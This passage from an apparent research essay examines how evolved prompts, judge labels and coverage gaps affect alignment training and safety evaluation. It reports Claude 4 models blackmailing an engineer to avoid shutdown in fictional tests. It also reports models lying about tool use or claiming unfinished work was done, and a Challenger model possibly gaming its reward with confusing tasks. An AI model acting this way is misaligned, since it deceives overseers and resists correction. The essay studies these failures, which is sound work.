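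EVA uses reward-model scores for a model's own answers to decide which prompts to evolve. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines a prompt's informativeness as the best score minus the worst for DPO, and as the best minus the average for methods that generate answers during training. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, these values are 0.5 and 0.3. EVA samples prompts in proportion to their informativeness, evolves them, trains on answers to the new versions, and then measures informativeness again.

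EVA raised a Gemma model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of challenging user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO and from 52.6% to 62.4% with a form of reinforcement learning. No human wrote any of the additional prompts. EVA doesn't need difficulty labels, and if a rewrite is too easy, EVA gives it less weight after the next measurement.

But a method that selects prompts by how much their answers' scores differ can miss whole cells of the grid. If a model complies with a certain kind of harmful request every time, and its answers all get similarly low scores, those prompts look uninformative even though the model badly needs training on them. Conversely, a faulty prompt can look informative because the reward model scores its answers erratically. Ye and colleagues tested EVA on three benchmarks of general helpfulness, which wouldn't reveal either problem.

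Harder prompts can also make it less clear which answer is better. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger model writes tasks and gets a higher reward when a Solver model answers them badly. A third model, the Judge, scores the answers. The Judge also has to improve, so it trains on pairs of answers in which one is assumed in advance to be better. One type of pair treats the Solver's answer as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer tasks.

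Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these pairs. It preferred the Solver's answer in 87.9% of comparisons in the first iteration but only about 66% later, so by its judgment the share of wrong labels rose from 12% to 34%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the typical difference between the answers shrank from about 2 logits to 0.7. They attribute this to harder tasks, on which both models do poorly. That is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause. The Challenger is rewarded whenever the Solver scores badly, so it may also have learned to write confusing tasks that nobody could answer well.

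In the other type of pair, the chosen answer comes from splitting the task into parts and combining the solutions, and the rejected one comes from answering the task all at once. Opus preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time at first, so most of those labels were wrong. From the fourth iteration it preferred the combined answer more than half the time, and later around 70% to 80%. Despite the wrong labels, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 20.8, compared with 16.4 when the Judge stayed fixed. Preference training can evidently tolerate many wrong labels. Still, a developer who evolves prompts for several rounds should check whether a judge can still tell the answers apart, since a harder prompt is of little use for preference training if the judge can't.

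### Whether test prompts predict behavior in use

Coverage matters for testing a model as well as for training it, and OpenAI has measured this more directly for testing than anyone has for training. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they counted again in the model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

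They compared this method with a set of difficult prompts, real ones on which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Evolved prompts resemble the difficult prompts because they are also meant to be hard. A model's failure rate on them may be useful for finding weaknesses, but it is probably a poor guide to how often the model will misbehave in use.

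Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of its conversations, and a judge model checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. These predictions are loose, but the true rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and WildChat is two to three years older than the conversations whose rates it was used to predict.

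Six kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool or claiming to have finished work that isn't done, tend to occur in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat has few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user. Williams and colleagues, who used OpenAI's own data, also had trouble predicting tool use. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse web search as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how the replies were generated or how the tools behaved.

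These results show that a large and varied collection of real requests can have nearly empty cells. A developer who drew seed prompts from WildChat would probably still have those gaps after several rounds of rewriting, because Evol-Instruct's operations make a chat request more demanding without turning it into a task with tools. The results are about evaluation, so they don't show that training on WildChat would leave a model unsafe with tools.

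### Safety training in chat and behavior with tools

Anthropic has evidence that a gap of this kind affected a real model. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat.

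Adding prompts of the missing kind helped only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas, and its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training worked even better with a much smaller set of examples in which the model, without using tools, advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

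Chat training can therefore carry over to agentic tasks, so an empty cell in the grid doesn't guarantee bad behavior there. Much seems to depend on the answers. Claude had written and revised both the advice prompts and the answers. Skipping the prompt revisions raised misbehavior to 2%, which was within the margin of error, while skipping the answer revisions raised it to 19%. The prompt revisions were meant to improve quality rather than difficulty, but the result is a reason to doubt that better prompts can make up for poor answers.

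Experiments on refusals are similarly mixed. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. The gap reached 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals alone, without any tool use. Harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models, which still made at least 95% of their harmless calls. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same training gave no clear result in other models.

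All of this evidence is about kinds of request. None of these researchers compared easy and hard requests of the same kind, so the results can't show that a shortage of hard prompts does similar damage.

### From a wrong label to a misbehaving model

Wrong difficulty labels can cause an alignment failure only if they hide a nearly empty cell, training in the other cells doesn't make up for it, and users send requests that belong in that cell. Researchers have measured errors in difficulty labels many times, though mostly on exam questions and benchmarks. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of deliberately removing hard pairs, and the clearest loss was in mathematics rather than in honesty or safety. Anthropic connected a gap in safety training to misbehavior, but the missing prompts were of a different kind, and difficulty labels had not hidden the gap.

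The whole sequence is therefore an inference. It is plausible because each step has happened somewhere, but nobody appears to have found a real alignment training set in which mislabeled prompts hid a gap in coverage, or a model that misbehaved because of such a gap.

A direct test would use two training sets with the same number of prompts labeled hard in every cell. In one set, a panel of models has confirmed that the prompts about refusing harm with tools are hard, while in the other, most of those prompts are easy. The developer would train a model on each set and give both models new, hard requests of that kind. The test would need about 700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between complying with 10% and 15% of harmful requests. The developer would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can differ by a few percentage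 points.
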